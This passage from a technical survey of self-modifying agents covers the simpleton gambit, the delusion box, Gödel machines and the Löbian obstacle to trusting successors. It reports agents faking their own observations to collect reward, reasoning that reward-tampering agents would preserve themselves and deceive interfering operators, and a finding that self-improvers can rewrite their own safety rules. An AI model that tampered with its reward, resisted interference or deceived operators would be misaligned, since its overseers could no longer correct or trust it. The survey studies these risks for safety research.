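Orseau and Ring are less sure about the prediction-seeking agent, which scores 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. The gambit would make its environment easy to predict, and an agent that knew this from the start would accept at once. But an agent that has to learn about its environment makes only a limited number of mistakes even without the gambit, so by the time it understands the offer, it may already predict well enough not to need it. There is no coherent way to offer the gambit to the survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original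 code, because it would have to give up that code in order to keep it.

The gambit also undermines the usual test of whether a learning agent is optimal, which compares its choices with those of a fully informed agent that has the same history. If the learning agent turns itself into a simpleton at the first step, the informed agent must do the same to share its history. The two then always agree, so the learning agent passes the test perfectly. Orseau and Ring looked for a better definition of optimality and found none without problems. They also argue that no reinforcement-learning agent can do well in every environment that makes such an offer, because an agent that always refuses misses the reward when the offer is genuine, while one that accepts a false offer may never earn any reward again.

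An agent that accepts a genuine offer makes no mistake by the standard of its own goal. Realistic valuation protects that goal, but it protects intelligence only as far as intelligence serves the goal. Foresight still matters when the bribe is smaller. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step, would earn 0.1 as a simpleton, and is offered an extra 0.3 per step to become one. A realistic agent compares 0.6 with 0.4 and refuses. An ignorant agent expects to keep its skills after taking the bribe, so it compares 0.6 with 0.9 and accepts. A hedonistic agent that can edit its utility function can raise its own utility without any offer from a scientist.

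### When the environment can also write the code

In their companion paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's code. First they add a "delusion box", which lets the agent alter its observations before they reach it. The box changes the agent's evidence but not its utility function, so Theorem 16 doesn't protect against it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins.

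Three of the four agents use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1 once the probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r), the same threshold as in the gambit. The goal-seeking agent fakes the shortest series of observations that meets its goal. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so if the real goal takes ten steps and a fake takes three, it uses the box when the probability that the box exists is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent feeds itself a sequence it can easily predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world outside the box from observations it wrote itself.

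An agent with the box behaves differently when it risks losing its code. Ring and Orseau analyse a simplified case in which the environment can replace a reinforcement-learning agent with a simpleton that gets no reward. The agent can give itself the full reward at every step while its code is intact, and it gets nothing once the code is gone. Its utility, like the survival agent's, is therefore 1 exactly when its code has survived, so the two agents have the same best policy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* similarly argues, though informally, that an agent able to tamper with its reward later has strong reasons to preserve itself and to deceive any operators who might interfere.

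The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because they can benefit from the box only by replacing their real observations, which leaves them blind to threats. A goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place and then retreat into the box, or it might pursue its goal in the real world if that seems less dangerous. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, because it needs its intelligence to run clever experiments. But it gains nothing from survival alone, so it keeps investigating, though more cautiously. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best suited of the four for building a general intelligence.

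The survival agent can lose its curiosity completely. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that responds to a certain action by deleting the agent's code for one step and then restoring it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it will never find out if the environment later becomes harmless.

Other designs may avoid the box. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* defines utility in terms of the agent's learned model of the world, so the agent needs accurate observations to score well. In one of his two examples, the agent scores 1 when its action matches the next value of an observable variable. It averages 0.875 if it watches the world and 0.5 if it blinds itself with the box, so it leaves the box alone. The examples are not a general proof, and Hibbard notes that an agent with a perfect model of a deterministic world would no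 longer need to observe it. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013) concluded that the broader problem of agents corrupting their own reward or utility remained unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain capacity. Theorem 16, published three years later, settles only the part in which an agent edits its own utility function, and only for an ideal agent.

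### Knowing what a rewrite does

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows how its actions will modify it. When it selects the name of a policy, it knows which policy it will get and how that policy would respond to every history. Without this knowledge, a realistic value function is of little use, because the agent considers the effects of a rewrite but may predict them wrongly.

Suppose the chess agent finds the command that sets its utility to 1 but takes it for an upgrade. It gives probability x to the upgrade working, in which case it would earn 0.9 per step from tomorrow, and otherwise expects 0.1. The rewrite then seems to be worth

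0.6 + 9 × (0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)) = 1.5 + 7.2x.

This exceeds 6 when x is above 0.625. An agent that is 70% confident will therefore enter the command, which lowers its real prospects to 1.5, even though it values the future realistically and wants only to win at chess.

The requirement is hard to meet even for an agent that can read all of the new code. If policies are programs, then to know how a successor would respond to every history, the agent must know whether the successor will always return a move, and no program can determine that for all code. The theorem also requires the initial policy to be exactly optimal, and Tětek and colleagues show that the guarantee fails for agents that are only approximately rational. Everitt and colleagues consider extending the theory to agents that learn what their rewrites do, instead of knowing it from the start, an important next step.

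## Rewriting only after a proof: the Gödel machine

Everitt and colleagues' safety theorem applies to an agent that already knows what each rewrite will do, but Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts without this knowledge. It rewrites its code only after proving, from axioms describing its own hardware and software, that the particular rewrite will raise its expected utility. It is a realistic agent, because it judges a rewrite by its present goal and by what the new code would do. Schmidhuber points out that it can't adopt a bogus utility function that would yield huge rewards, because it would first have to prove that the change is useful by its present utility function.

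### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine is a computer whose memory, a long string of bits called s, changes once per clock cycle according to fixed rules. Some of the bits hold the time, the latest input and the latest output. Others hold the software, p, which at first consists of two programs running side by side. One is the initial policy for acting in the world, which can be any existing method, such as Q-learning. The other is a proof searcher, which generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove that they are useful. Schmidhuber calls the current candidate *switchprog*. It is a program that can overwrite any part of p when it runs, including the proof searcher.

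The usual goal is to maximise expected total reward:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

where Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the end of the machine's life. There is no discount factor. Schmidhuber allows any other utility function that a formula can express, such as reward in the worst case. Proof search takes time that the machine could spend earning reward, so the utility function automatically counts its cost.

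The searcher reasons from six kinds of axiom:

| Axioms | What they describe | Example for a machine that plays chess online |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | how the memory changes in each cycle | the instruction pointer goes up by 1 unless the program jumps |
| Reward | what inputs are worth, and what computation and outputs cost | the message "you won" adds 1 to the total |
| Environment | which inputs can follow which outputs | the server answers every legal move |
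| Uncertainty | arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings | the chances of a win, a draw and a loss add up to 1 |
| Initial state | what the memory holds at the start, including the code | bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Utility | the goal | expected total reward up to time T |

The searcher can add a line to a proof in only three ways. It can append an axiom, apply an inference rule to earlier lines, or record what part of the memory holds at a given time. Recording saves work because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. But some bits change while the machine is reading them. The instruction pointer, for example, changes with every instruction of the reading routine. The machine therefore records bits only after checking that they will stay the same.

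No other instruction can add to the proof, so every line follows from the axioms and the recorded observations. The machine never has to verify a finished proof separately.

### The target theorem

An instruction called *check* tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, which has this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The switch bit is a bit of memory that starts at 0. The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set to the value shown". The left side is the expected utility if the bit is 1 at time t₁ and the machine runs switchprog. The right side is the expected utility if the bit is 0 and the machine keeps running its current software, which will continue to search for other rewrites.

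The time stamp t₁ is needed because a rewrite that helps now may not help later. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It can probably prove that it should change its plans and leave at once, but the same claim would be false at 8.31. Checking a theorem also takes time, so t₁ must still be in the future when the searcher completes the proof.

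If *check* finds a target theorem and t₁ is still far enough away, it sets the switch bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to switchprog. Nothing else in the machine can set the bit or start switchprog. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any rewrite it can prove is no worse than not rewriting.

### One rewrite from start to finish

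Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Suppose the subroutine tests whether an inference rule applies to two formulas and takes 200 cycles per test. A better version takes 100. Installing it takes 10,000 cycles, so it pays for itself after 100 tests, and the machine has 10¹⁵ cycles left to live. The rewrite might go like this:

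1. The searcher writes a program that copies the new subroutine over the old one, and makes this program the current switchprog.
2. It takes the old subroutine's code from the initial-state axioms and the effect of each instruction from the hardware axioms. It proves that both versions always give the same answer and that the new one takes half as long.
3. It proves that the faster searcher will get through the same candidate proofs sooner, even after the 10,000 cycles spent on installation.
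4. It proves that the time saved raises expected reward, which gives a target theorem with t₁ = 5,000,000.
5. At cycle 4,990,000, *check* recognises the theorem and sets the switch bit. Once cycle 5,000,000 has passed, switchprog installs the new subroutine.

The machine doesn't need to calculate either utility, only to prove which is greater. Step 4 is still harder than it looks, because finding later rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, and the machine has to prove this about a searcher that uses the same axioms as the current one. Löb's theorem blocks the most direct proof, a problem Fallenstein and Soares study for self-improving agents in general. The machine might avoid this problem by giving the saved cycles to its chess policy. The searcher would then reach each candidate at about the same time as before, and the proof would only have to show that extra thinking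 time helps at chess.

### Why the comparison includes later rewrites

The Global Optimality Theorem applies to any utility function that can be written as a formula. It states that, if the axioms are consistent, whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, running switchprog now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

In the proof, the machine either runs switchprog at time t₁ or keeps searching. If it keeps searching, it will install any rewrite it later proves better, so the right side of the target theorem already includes the value of that rewrite. If waiting were the better choice, the right side would be at least as large as the left. Schmidhuber argues that the machine could not then have proved the right side smaller, assuming the axioms are consistent.

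Suppose the present chess policy would earn 600 over the rest of the machine's life. Rewrite A would earn 800, but it deletes the proof searcher to make room for a table of endgames. If the machine doesn't switch to A, it will find and install rewrite B tomorrow and earn 900 in total. The target theorem for A is therefore false, even though A beats the present policy. If A kept the searcher, the machine might gain by installing A today and B tomorrow.

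Schmidhuber concludes that a proof of a target theorem also covers all the later rewrites that the current rewrite makes possible. The machine doesn't need a chain of additional programs, each supervising changes to the one before, to oversee changes to the searcher.

However, the theorem calls a rewrite "globally optimal" only in comparison with what the first searcher, using the machine's axioms, would go on to do. Suppose that B does not exist, and that a rewrite C would earn 950 but the axioms are too weak to prove it useful. The machine will never install C, so C adds nothing to the value of waiting. The machine then installs A, and A counts as globally optimal. The same happens if C can be proved useful but the first searcher would not find the proof within the machine's lifetime.

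A contributor to *AI reflection problem*, an online discussion, asks whether the machine would ever find a first rewrite, since that rewrite has to beat everything that might come later. In simple cases it would. If pressing a lever gives the maximum reward, the machine can easily prove that no other plan beats pressing it forever. Schmidhuber gives a similar example where the initial policy is a computable version of AIXI with an extremely long set-up phase, and a short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever. The contributor sees no reason why the search should end when the best strategy is uncomputable or can't be proved optimal. A modest rewrite could still pass if it left the searcher in place, because the machine would only have to prove that making the rewrite now is better than making it later. But proving that brings back the problem in step 4.

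### How the machine searches for proofs

The simplest way to find a proof is to go through all proofs in order of length, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead goes through proof techniques, his term for programs that write proofs. A short program can write a long proof, for example by looping through a thousand similar cases.

Each technique w has a weight P(w), which is smaller for longer programs. If the programming language has K instructions and w is l instructions long, the weight can be K⁻ˡ. In phase i of the search, every technique whose weight is at least 2⁻ⁱ runs for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, and then the search undoes its effects.

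Suppose a technique has weight 1/8 and needs 100 steps to produce a target theorem. It gets 64 steps in phase 9 and 128 in phase 10, so it succeeds in phase 10. Because the weights add up to at most 1, phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and the whole search takes at most 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 steps, not counting the time for undoing. In general, if the technique needs f steps, the search needs fewer than 4f/P(w).

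Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in order of complexity. As the problems get harder and f grows, the search time grows only in proportion to f, because 1/P(w) stays the same. But 1/P(w) can be enormous. In a language with 16 instructions, a technique that is 30 instructions long has 1/P(w) = 16³⁰, or about 10³⁶. If the technique needs a million steps, the search may take around 10⁴² steps, which would take a computer running 10¹⁸ steps per second about three million times the age of the universe.

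In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005), Schmidhuber makes the same complaint about Hutter's earlier methods, whose fixed proof searchers cause constant slowdowns, typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher, so it could in principle remove most of its own slowdown. After a success, it can also spend half its time on techniques that build on the one that worked. Neither ability helps with the first rewrite, which the machine has to find with its initial searcher. Designers can shorten that search by adding useful theorems as extra axioms, though Schmidhuber leaves open which ones to add. They can also start with a different searcher, because the Global Optimality Theorem holds for any searcher.

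### Is consistency enough?

The proof of the theorem goes from "the machine has proved that the rewrite is better" to "the rewrite is better". This step requires the target theorem to be true, but even a consistent theory can prove false statements.

The simplest failure comes from a false axiom about the environment. Suppose one axiom is that a certain opening always wins. It contradicts nothing else in the theory, so the theory is consistent. The machine can then prove that it should rewrite itself to play only this opening, and it may lose half its games as a result.

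Observations can also make the machine's theory inconsistent. If the machine has an axiom that a certain opening always wins, losing a game with that opening and recording the loss as a theorem creates a contradiction. The machine can then prove every target theorem, however bad the rewrite. So even if the theory is consistent when designers switch the machine on, it may not stay consistent. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these contradictions. For example, one lost game does not contradict an axiom that the opening wins 99% of the time, though that axiom may also be false.

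A machine with true axioms about the world can still make a bad choice if its arithmetic is unsound. Let A be a sound theory that describes the machine and its environment, and let B be A plus the false axiom that A is inconsistent. B is consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a machine that reasons in B can run forever but has only 1,000 chess games left, worth at most 1 each. Someone offers it a prize of 1,000,000 for finding a contradiction in A. The search has no deadline, but to take the offer the machine must accept at time t₁ and give up chess. B proves that a contradiction exists and that a complete search will find it, so accepting is worth 1,000,000 and refusing is worth at most 1,000. The machine therefore accepts, but because A is consistent, the search never ends and the machine earns nothing.

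A deadline for the prize would prevent this error. B can verify any finite calculation, so it proves that a search of a given length finds no contradiction. Because B is consistent, it does not also prove that the search finds one. Consistency is therefore enough if the axioms about the world are true and finite calculations can determine both utilities. Otherwise the theorem needs the stronger assumption that every target theorem the machine proves is true, which soundness guarantees. *escaping the loebian obstacle* argues more generally that an agent has to believe its logic is sound before it can confidently apply its own reasoning, although it cannot prove this within that logic.

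### Comparing the actual bit with the other one

When the machine sets the switch bit to 1, the right side of the target theorem describes something that does not happen. An ordinary "if … then" statement could not express it usefully. In logic, "if the bit is 0, the machine loses every game" is true whenever the bit is not 0, so a machine that could prove that the bit will be 1 could prove anything about the alternative. Schmidhuber's formula avoids this problem by using the expected utility starting from the memory at time t₁ with one bit replaced, which is a definite quantity even if the machine never reaches that state.

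But the altered bit has to affect what the machine does. As Schmidhuber describes it, *check* sets the bit, waits for t₁ to pass and starts switchprog, without reading the bit again. If the bit changed to 0 during the wait, switchprog would run anyway. The two sides of the target theorem would then normally be equal, making the strict inequality false. The fix is to make *check* read the bit at t₁ and go back to searching if it is 0. The alternative to switching is then a machine that has just proved a target theorem without acting on it. Such a machine might soon prove a similar theorem with a later time stamp, so "not switching" may often mean switching slightly later.

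The formula also uses the same environment state, Env(t₁), on both sides. If an opponent has read the machine's code, predicted the rewrite and prepared for it, the machine calculates the value of not switching against an opponent who has prepared for the switch.

### The limits that Schmidhuber accepts

Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. He adds that for some environments and utility functions, it will never prove a target theorem. A real machine will also miss improvements whose proofs are too long for its time and memory. He is less troubled by Rice's theorem, because the theorem concerns how programs behave on infinitely many inputs, while a machine with a limited life meets only finitely many events.

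He also argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. This is unconvincing, because programmers regularly adopt changes based on tests. If a new chess program beats the old one in 900 games out of 1,000, they can reasonably install it without a proof. A Gödel machine could install it only if it could prove from its axioms that such a result makes the rewrite worthwhile.

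Rewriting does not extend what the machine can compute in principle. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the proof searcher and the proposed program as parts of the machine's state. If the machine's resources stay fixed and a program can carry out every step, one unchanging program can simulate the whole history of rewrites. A proof that a rewrite raises utility is therefore no evidence that the new version can solve problems the machine could not compute before.

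### Proofs are now easier to find than axioms

Nobody appears to have built a complete Gödel machine. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Steunebrink describes an attempt in Schmidhuber's group. The machine had a solver, a searcher and a scheduler, and ran on a system that lets programs inspect and change themselves while running. On an ordinary desktop computer, it had about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. Steunebrink considered that part solved, but the team was still working on describing the system's behaviour in a form that the system could reason about. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle.

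A more recent system also requires a proof before self-modification, but the proof need not show higher utility. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules. It accepts a change only with a proof that the new rules extend the old ones without disturbing them. The proof must be written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The interpreter allowed a change that lets a number act as a multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It refused a change that would double every numerical result. The requirement keeps old behaviour intact, but useless extensions can also meet it.

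Critics have long objected that computers cannot find the kind of proofs the Gödel machine needs. One form of this objection, that AI systems prove nothing substantial without human help, appears in Schmidhuber's list of frequent questions and is now out of date. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

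Proofs about software are closer to what a Gödel machine needs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The hardware axioms also look achievable. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a complete program running under Linux on x86, a common type of processor. A language model could replace Schmidhuber's exhaustive search, because *check* does not depend on where a proof came from.

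A Gödel machine depends on its proof checker being correct. Xena mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, and advises testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. In a Gödel machine, such a bug could let the checker accept a false target theorem, and a searcher that tries every way of satisfying *check* might well find the bug.

None of these results supplies axioms for a real environment. A security proof covers what a piece of code does on a modelled processor, whereas a target theorem compares the machine's total future reward with and without the rewrite. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification and choosing the model and its assumptions. For a Gödel machine, that includes describing how opponents, customers or the weather will behave.

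Schmidhuber replies that the environment axioms can be weak, perhaps stating only that the environment follows some unknown computable probability distribution. But the machine can probably prove very little from such axioms. They allow environments that stop rewarding the machine as soon as it answers faster than before, where even the faster subroutine is not an improvement. The designers must rule out such environments or give them low probability, and every assumption they add may be false.

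Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that these proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems evaluated on noisy data. Their design, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, accepts rewrites based on evidence instead. For changes whose effects are mostly internal, like the faster subroutine, the objection that such proofs cannot be found is therefore much weaker than it used to be, but it remains strong for changes whose value depends on how the outside world behaves.

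### Rebuilding the machine from Kleene's theorem

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, arrive at the Gödel machine from a different starting point. They begin with a loop that takes a program's code, simulates it for at most T steps, evaluates the record of the simulation and outputs a modified program. Kleene's recursion theorem then provides a program that applies this loop to its own code. (They state the theorem in a form that yields a program behaving like its modified version. The form given earlier yields one that outputs the modified version, as the loop requires.)

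They turn this program into a Gödel machine by adding a set of axioms and a utility function and replacing the loop's evaluator and modifier. The new evaluator accepts a rewrite only if the record contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose time stamp has not passed. The new modifier is Schmidhuber's proof search, which either applies the proven switchprog or leaves the code unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues call two systems rewrite-equivalent if they start with the same code, produce the same new code at each rewrite, and respond to the environment in the same way between rewrites. They argue, by induction on the rewrites, that every Gödel machine is rewrite-equivalent to a program of the kind they construct, and vice versa. This is partly expected, because they took the acceptance test and the search from Schmidhuber's design. Their new contribution is to show that Kleene's theorem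 can supply all the self-reference the machine needs.

The equivalence also has limits. If a simulation runs past the moment of a rewrite, the construction discards the extra steps, which works only if the machine has not yet sent their outputs to the environment. Simulating a program also usually takes longer than running it, and Schmidhuber's utility function depends on computing time, so two systems could make the same rewrites and still earn different rewards.

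Zhang and colleagues conclude from the equivalence that the Global Optimality Theorem also holds for their programs. They write that consistency guarantees the truth of the utility comparison the machine proves, so their version has the same gap as Schmidhuber's. Elsewhere they state that a self-improver of their general type inevitably gives up global optimality and approaches it only as T grows without limit. The two claims about optimality are compatible only if the second concerns programs that judge rewrites by limited simulations instead of proofs.

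Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program of their general type can, with a suitable evaluator and modifier, rewrite any part of its own code, including any safety rule. A Gödel machine would remove such a rule only after proving that the removal raises expected utility, but the rule has no other protection. They conclude that a rule that must hold unconditionally must be enforced from outside, by hardware or an institution that the program cannot rewrite.

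## Why an agent cannot vouch for its equal

A Gödel machine can justify a faster proof searcher only if the theory it already uses gives it a reason to rely on proofs it has not yet seen. Fallenstein and Soares study this problem in a simpler agent, where the step that fails is easier to find.

### A fallback, a suggester and a verifier

The agent makes one observation o and then takes one action a. The action includes the state the agent leaves itself in, so it covers self-modification. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking a after observing o, on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the Gödel machine, the agent proves things about this number instead of calculating it, using a definition of EU in the language of a formal theory T, such as the standard axioms of set theory.

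The agent has three parts:

- The fallback policy f gives a default action, f(o), for every observation. It can be as cautious as doing nothing.
- The suggester looks for something better. It returns an action together with a proof, or reports that it found none.
- The verifier checks the proof. It carries out the suggested action only if the proof is a valid proof in T of the target theorem EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)). Otherwise the agent takes the fallback action.

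Nobody has to trust the suggester, because the worst it can do is fail to suggest a good action. If T is sound, the whole agent does at least as well as its fallback, because it takes either the fallback action or an action that T proves is at least as good.

### What the agent must prove about its successor

Suppose the action a installs a successor of the same design, which will make its own observation o′ and respond with the action π′(o′). The successor has its own suggester and fallback f′, and its verifier checks proofs in T. EU′(o′, a′) is the expected utility if the successor takes a′ after observing o′. With probability p\*, the installation fails and the successor never gets to choose, in which case the expected utility is u\*.

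The parent can derive the target theorem for a from four premises, provided that T proves each of them:

1. Installing the successor is worth what the successor will achieve: EU(o, a) = p\*u\* + Σ p(o′) EU′(o′, π′(o′)), where p(o′) is the probability of the observation o′.
2. The new fallback is good enough: p\*u\* + Σ p(o′) EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
3. After every observation, the successor either takes its fallback action or takes an action that T proves to be at least as good.
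4. If T proves that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, then it is.

The third and fourth premises imply that the successor never does worse than its own fallback. The sum in the first premise is therefore at least as large as the sum in the second, which is at least EU(o, f(o)), and this proves the target theorem.

Suppose the chess program's fallback is to keep playing simple moves, which wins 55% of games. It considers a successor whose own fallback beats weak opponents 80% of the time and strong ones 40% of the time. Tomorrow's opponent is weak with probability 0.50 and strong with probability 0.49, and with probability 0.01 the installation crashes and the program loses the game. The new fallback alone gives a 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.4 = 0.596 chance of winning. If the successor departs from its fallback only for something at least as good, installing it gives at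 least that chance, and the parent does not need to know any of the moves it will play.

The first two premises concern the environment, and a parent can hope to prove them if it knows its surroundings well. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, describes one such setting, a simulated grid called Botworld where robots can build and program other robots. The parent can prove the third premise by inspecting the successor's code. Soares points out that this code need not resemble the parent's, as long as the parent can prove that the successor chooses in the required way.

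The fourth premise is the statement that fails. From outside, anyone who believes that T is sound will grant it, and the argument for the original agent used it without comment. But here T itself has to prove it. In general form, the parent needs T to prove, for statements A of the relevant kind,

Prov(A) → A

or "if T proves A, then A".

If A is the statement 0 = 1, the formula becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T proves that 0 is not 1, this is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which is Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T does not prove Con(T), so it cannot prove every instance of the formula.

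The parent only wants to rely on proofs about chess moves, but Löb's theorem applies even to this limited kind of trust. T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements T already proves, so excluding statements like 0 = 1 doesn't avoid the problem.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved that a theory can establish "if I prove A, then A" only in the useless case where it already proves A:

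If T proves Prov(A) → A, then T proves A.

Löb's theorem settled a question of Leon Henkin's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to Prov(H), the reverse of Gödel's sentence G. T proves Prov(H) → H by construction, so by the theorem it also proves H.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold for Peano arithmetic and stronger theories:

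- (a) If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A).
- (b) T proves that if Prov(A → B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
- (c) T proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)).

The second fact is that T can derive B from A and "A implies B". The third is that T can prove the first.

Suppose that T proves Prov(A) → A. By the method that produced G, we can construct a sentence L for which T proves the equivalence

L if and only if (Prov(L) → A).

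Loosely, L amounts to "if T proves L, then A". Each of the following lines is then a theorem of T:

1. L → (Prov(L) → A). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → A). Apply (a) to line 1, then (b).
3. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)). Apply (b) again, this time to the implication inside the brackets of line 2.
4. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)). This is (c).
5. Prov(L) → Prov(A). Combine lines 3 and 4.
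6. Prov(L) → A. Combine line 5 with the assumption that Prov(A) → A.
7. L. Line 6 is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so the left-hand side follows.
8. Prov(L). Apply (a) to line 7.
9. A. Combine lines 6 and 8.

The assumption enters only at line 6. Everything before it holds for any statement A, true or false.

With 0 = 1 in place of A, the theorem becomes "if T proves its own consistency, then T proves 0 = 1", which is Gödel's second theorem again. Löb also showed that Peano arithmetic can prove its own version of the result, Prov(Prov(A) → A) → Prov(A). This formula is the main axiom of a logic called GL, which describes how provability behaves. Robert Solovay later proved that GL captures every general law of provability that Peano arithmetic can establish, so an agent has no further law of this kind to exploit. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*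 (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) verifies Solovay's theorem and both of Gödel's theorems in Lean.

### What the theorem does to the fourth premise

The parent does not know which action the successor will take, so it needs the fourth premise for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T would then have to prove outright that each of these actions is at least as good as the successor's fallback. Fallenstein and Soares remark that this would make the new fallback the worst possible policy. A parent that could prove this would not need the verifier.

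The problem is harder for bad actions. The chess program can easily prove that resigning is worse than a simple move. To be sure that its successor won't resign, it also has to prove that T does not prove the opposite. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that T fails to prove some statement is also a proof that T is consistent. The program cannot prove that, so it cannot rule out that its successor will find a proof that resigning is best and act on it, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

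The three facts about provability follow from what a proof is, so an agent that acts on checked proofs cannot avoid Löb's theorem by adopting a logic that lacks one of them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes roughly that approach. In the logic it proposes, an agent's beliefs are consistent, but the agent does not automatically believe that it knows whatever it believes, and Löb's theorem is no longer derivable.

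Dropping (b) and (c) would not make complete trust possible. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach 2026) gives a short argument that needs only (a). Suppose T proves Prov(A) → A for every A, including Gödel's sentence G. By the construction of G, T also proves that Prov(G) implies "not G". Together these give "not Prov(G)", which is equivalent to G. So T proves G, and by (a) it also proves Prov(G), which contradicts "not Prov(G)".

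### Why the premise cannot become an axiom

If T cannot prove the premise, the designers could try adding it as an axiom. The result depends on which theory the axiom is about.

Suppose we add to a theory T the axiom "if T proves A, then A" for every sentence A, and call the stronger theory T₁. If T is sound, so is T₁, and an agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T. But it cannot approve a successor that reasons in T₁, because the new axioms cover only proofs in T, which do not use those axioms. Halbach describes how repeating this step gives T₂, T₃ and so on without end. He calls it a mystery why anyone who accepts a theory ought also to accept that it is sound, when the theory itself does not imply this.

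Alternatively, the axiom can refer to the theory that contains it, using the same technique that lets a program refer to its own code. The new theory S has the axiom "if S proves A, then A" for every statement A. By Löb's theorem, S proves every A, so S is inconsistent. A verifier that uses S no longer filters out any actions, because every action the suggester could propose, including resigning on the first move, has a valid proof.

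The agent in this second case fails because it relies on its successor's judgement, and the successor relies on the next one's, with nothing to guarantee that any of them does the work. This problem has little to do with mathematical logic in particular. The procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever, comes from the same kind of trust.

### The original tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 draft for MIRI, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Each of their agents has a goal and may take an action only after proving that the action is safe, meaning that it will either achieve the goal or change nothing that matters. The agent does not compare the action with a fallback or calculate expected utility. One possible action is to build another agent.

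Suppose a parent builds a child with the same rule and the same theory T. From the child's code, the parent can prove:

for every action b, if the child takes b, then Prov(b is safe).

To show that building the child is safe, it needs:

for every action b, if the child takes b, then b is safe.

The only difference is the Prov, and removing it requires the step that Löb's theorem rules out. If that step were allowed, the child could approve a grandchild by the same argument, and the rule would repeat in each generation like a pattern of tiles.

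Both lines begin "for every action b", and neither mentions a particular action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require this of any acceptable solution and call it the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict something smarter than themselves. An agent may reason about all of its successor's actions at once, but it must not depend on working out which one the successor will take. The Alignment Forum's article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to expect it to play well because they knew how it searched through possible games.

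Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, restate tiling in terms of motive, so that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. An agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version. They add that a desirable property is unlikely to tile alone. Any other property that the argument for keeping it relies on must also last, or the next agent cannot use that argument. For example, a chess program's rule against resigning is not secure if the next program can replace the verifier that enforces it.

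### The agent's own past and future

The obstacle applies equally to an agent that never changes its code. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report from a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that runs short of memory and writes a theorem in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true, so it has to find the proof again. The agent might also see an exact copy of itself choose an action when facing the same hard decision, yet be unable to save time by taking the same action.

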